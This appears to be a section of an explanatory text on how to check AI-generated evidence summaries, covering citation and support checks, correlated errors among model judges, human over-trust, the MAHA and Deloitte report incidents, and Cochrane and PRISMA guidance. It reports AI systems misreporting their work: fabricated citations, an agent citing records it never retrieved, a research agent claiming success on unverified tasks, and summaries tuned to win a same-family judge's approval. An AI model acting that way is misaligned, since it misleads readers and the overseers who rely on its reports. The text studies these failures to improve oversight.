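### Four errors in one summary

Suppose a model writes this summary of the invented stroke drug:

> At 10 mg a day, the drug cut the risk of stroke by 25% (trial A). Trial B also found significantly fewer strokes, and trial D found fewer deaths. The drug is effective at preventing strokes.

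The first sentence is accurate. The rest of the summary contains four errors.

| Error | Checking that the source exists | Comparing the sentence with its source | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial D is invented | Catches it | Catches it | Following the citation |
| Trial B's result was not statistically significant | Misses it | Catches it | Reading trial B |
| Trial C, which found more strokes at 40 mg, is missing | Misses it | Misses it | A new search |
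| "Is effective" is too strong | Misses it | Probably misses it | Weighing all the trials together |

The last sentence would probably pass a comparison with trial A, because that trial's abstract might report that the drug prevents strokes. The claim is too strong only in light of the other trials.

### Does the source exist?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links that ten models and agents cited. It counted a link as invented if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, depending on the system. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate. It cited an average of 113 links per report, about 15 of them invented. Some of the links counted as invented may have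 pointed to real pages that the archive never saved.

Software can remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and had them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

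A stricter check tests whether the agent retrieved each source it cited. Gumus used a program to compare the citations in each EvidenceAgentBench answer with the agent's log, and found that in 8 of 780 runs the agent cited a record it had never retrieved. In a pilot, a language model had done this check, but it wrongly flagged some records the agent had retrieved and missed some it hadn't. Most users of commercial products can't run the check because they don't have the log.

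Automatic citation checks can also raise false alarms. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to any publication. After a reader questioned the figure, İlter checked the references again and found only 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original software had garbled many of the identifiers when reading the references from PDF files.

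Some fabrications are hard to detect because they combine parts of real papers. One of the 13 paired the correct identifier for a real 2023 paper with invented authors and an altered title. Anyone who followed the identifier would have found a real paper on the right subject. Nine of the fabrications were such mixtures, and an automatic comparison of author names flagged only two. İlter had to read the entries to find the others.

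### Does the source support the sentence?

A person or a model checks for support by comparing each sentence with the passage it cites. This comparison is the NLI task described earlier, and it catches many errors that a link check misses.

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, applied both checks to 4,863 citations that three models gave while answering open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the citations were to papers that did not exist. A language model compared the rest with the titles and abstracts of the cited papers and judged that 15.9% did not support the claim. A second model put the share at 10.6%. Non-experts who checked a small sample flagged a smaller share, and medical experts have not yet checked any, so the true rate is uncertain.

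In one case, a model wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests investment reports, describes a similar case, in which an agent gave the correct price of a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed. A failed citation check therefore shows that the evidence is missing, and someone still has to check whether the claim is true.

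These errors often arise when an agent combines several documents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source deep research systems, each made up of several agents that pass text to one another. They checked each sentence an agent wrote against the material it had received, and counted unsupported statements and faulty citations as mistakes. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62%. The agents ran on different models, which may explain part of the gap.

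In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. About a third of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. The researchers told the agent not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of other agents' notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about 5 percentage points. The method for finding errors matched people's final labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

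*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, concludes that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. For instance, a sentence that accurately reports a retracted study would pass a check against the cited passage. The survey adds that checks of individual claims can't penalise a report for omissions. Even an audit of the whole chain would start from the sentences in the report, so it would not reveal that trial C was missing.

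### Repeating the question

Asking the same question again can expose an unstable answer. Gumus ran each of four agents three times on every question. Their average scores were close, between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1, but the share of questions on which all three answers passed ranged from 71% to 89%. Some agents were therefore less reliable than their averages suggested.

If a second answer differs from the first, at least one of them needs checking. Matching answers may still share an error, because an agent's biased choice of documents tends to recur from run to run, as Xiao and colleagues found.

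### Asking a second model

A second model would be a strong check if its errors were independent of the first model's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far that is true. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of everyday sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The reference label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

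effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A group of k models counts as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models would count as nine votes if φ were 0 and as one vote if φ were 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

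The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the pairs.

Every model mislabeled the same 51 pairs. About half of the wrong labels on those pairs were "contradiction", although people had chosen that label for only 16.5% of all pairs. A second model may therefore confirm a contradiction that doesn't exist. However, people also disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the models' errors are debatable. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current.

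Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer to a science question.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. This means at least one model was right on about 90% of the questions the majority got wrong, and a person who reviewed every question on which any model dissented would have seen those errors. That could mean a lot of reviewing, because models also dissent when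 the majority is right.

A second model that receives only the finished summary and its sources cannot find a trial that is missing from both. To find it, the model would have to run its own search, preferably with different search terms and in a different database.

### Using a language model as a judge

Developers also use language models to grade answers, and a product could use such a judge to hold back poor ones. Jung and colleagues tested the judge in SciConBench on 129 facts. The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but in their final labels the doctors marked only 19 of the facts as contradicting the review, which is a small sample for estimating how well the judge detects such contradictions.

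The judge could also compare each answer with the Cochrane review. A reader asking a new question usually has no such reference, so a judge would have to rely on the sources the agent found or on its own memory.

Changing the judge can change the results even when two judges mostly agree. Gumus had a second model regrade the EvidenceAgentBench answers. For answers written with the review available, the two judges agreed on 94% of decisions. Most disagreements were over the penalty for citing an irrelevant source. In a sample that also included answers written without the review, the second judge applied this penalty to 43% of answers and the first to 1%. When the review was available, the differences between agents were too small to rank any pair using the first judge's grades, but three pairs could be ranked using the second's.

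The two judges found similar rates of the error most relevant to overstated conclusions, which is wording that doesn't match the certainty of the evidence. The first found it in 26.3% of the answers and the second in 27.7%, but this agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Ding and colleagues add that model judges tend to favour text resembling their own. If a system rewrites a summary until a judge from the same model family approves it, the summary may score higher without becoming more accurate. The survey also cites an audit of a research agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results had been verified.

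### How well do people check?

Human checking is slow. The doctors who labelled facts for SciConBench needed about six minutes per fact, so a conclusion with 30 facts would take about three hours. At the same pace, checking one claim for each of the 113 links in an average Gemini report would take more than 11 hours.

Checking a model's data extraction can still be faster than extracting the data by hand. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which people who checked Claude's work were slightly more accurate than people working without it. According to an online summary of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, using Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with Claude and 2.7% without.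 With Claude, precision was 98.9% and recall was 89.4%, which suggests that the recorded data were nearly always right but that about a tenth of the data were missing. The checkers evidently did not fill all the gaps. An empty field is easy to overlook because it may mean that the paper did not report the item.

*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a much smaller study of screening with TrialMind, the review system mentioned earlier. Two people chose the ten most relevant papers from lists of 100. When TrialMind had ranked the list first, their recall was 71% higher in relative terms and they took 44% less time. These figures are very rough because there were only two participants. They also don't show how carefully the participants judged the papers, since someone who copied TrialMind's top ten would also have been fast.

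This kind of copying is an example of over-trust, which means accepting a model's output without testing it. Ding and colleagues describe experiments that give reasons to expect over-trust, although most concern other tasks. In one, people who treated an AI as an authority on predictions gave up guaranteed rewards, and kept doing so after its predictions failed. An AI's explanations did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad. Some people instead relied on the AI too little because they overestimated their own skill.

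Reviewers also need to see the trial reports as well as the finished summary. In another experiment, people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only the output of its programs, and the agent never fully completed a task. It made progress again once they could see the code.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions openly and produce answers that require little effort to check. This would make it easier to find the error about trial B, but a person would still have to search separately to find trial C. Searching before reading the model's answer would also reduce the risk of anchoring. About a third of the climate scientists who revised Gemini's report thought anchoring had affected them. The extra search would use up some of the time the model saves.

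### Errors in two government reports

Some AI errors have passed every check before publication. In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on children's health. Journalists at the news site NOTUS checked its citations and reported that seven of the studies did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written a paper the report attributed to her. The Washington Post then found that some of the links contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

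NOTUS also contacted researchers about real studies that the report cited. One said the report used her team's review as evidence about psychotherapy, although the review had compared only drugs. A link check would have missed this error.

Later that year, Deloitte Australia corrected a report on welfare compliance that it had written for the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. In the corrected version, Deloitte removed invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. It agreed to repay part of its fee.

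In both cases, outsiders noticed because they knew the field or asked someone who did. Invented sources are also the easiest of the four errors to prove. Journalists have much less to find in a report that only omits a study or overstates its conclusion, so publicised cases probably underrepresent those errors.

### Rules for reviewers

The main guidance for review teams is RAISE, which stands for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, a webinar from October 2026, introduces its framework for deciding whether a tool is ready for use. The framework covers five areas:

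- the purpose of the tool
- the source of the data used to train, test and validate it
- whether it has been validated and performs well enough
- how usable it is, and whether the team has the skills to use it
- its transparency, licences, availability and documentation

A team that writes its own prompt for a general chatbot also has to consider how to evaluate that prompt, because small changes in wording can strongly affect which studies the model keeps. Cochrane's *Building and evaluating AI tools*, a webinar from November 2026, applies the same evaluation concepts to such prompts and to commercial products.

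Cochrane also has a 2025 joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, three other organisations that produce or support systematic reviews. Under the statement, reviewers are responsible for their reviews, including any decision to use AI. They must use AI with human oversight, report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and be able to show that AI will not compromise the review's rigour. Cochrane's CESAR study is meant to supply some of the evidence on performance that reviewers need.

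Under the 2020 version of PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, teams should likewise describe any automation tools they used to select studies, collect data or assess the risk of bias. The PRISMA flow diagram, which shows how many records the team removed at each stage, has a space for the number that automation tools excluded.

PRISMA also asks teams to cite studies that seemed to meet the criteria but were excluded, and to explain why. If a team read trial C in full and rejected it because of the dose, a reader could find the citation and object. But the trial would usually be counted only in a total in the flow diagram if a model rejected it from its abstract.
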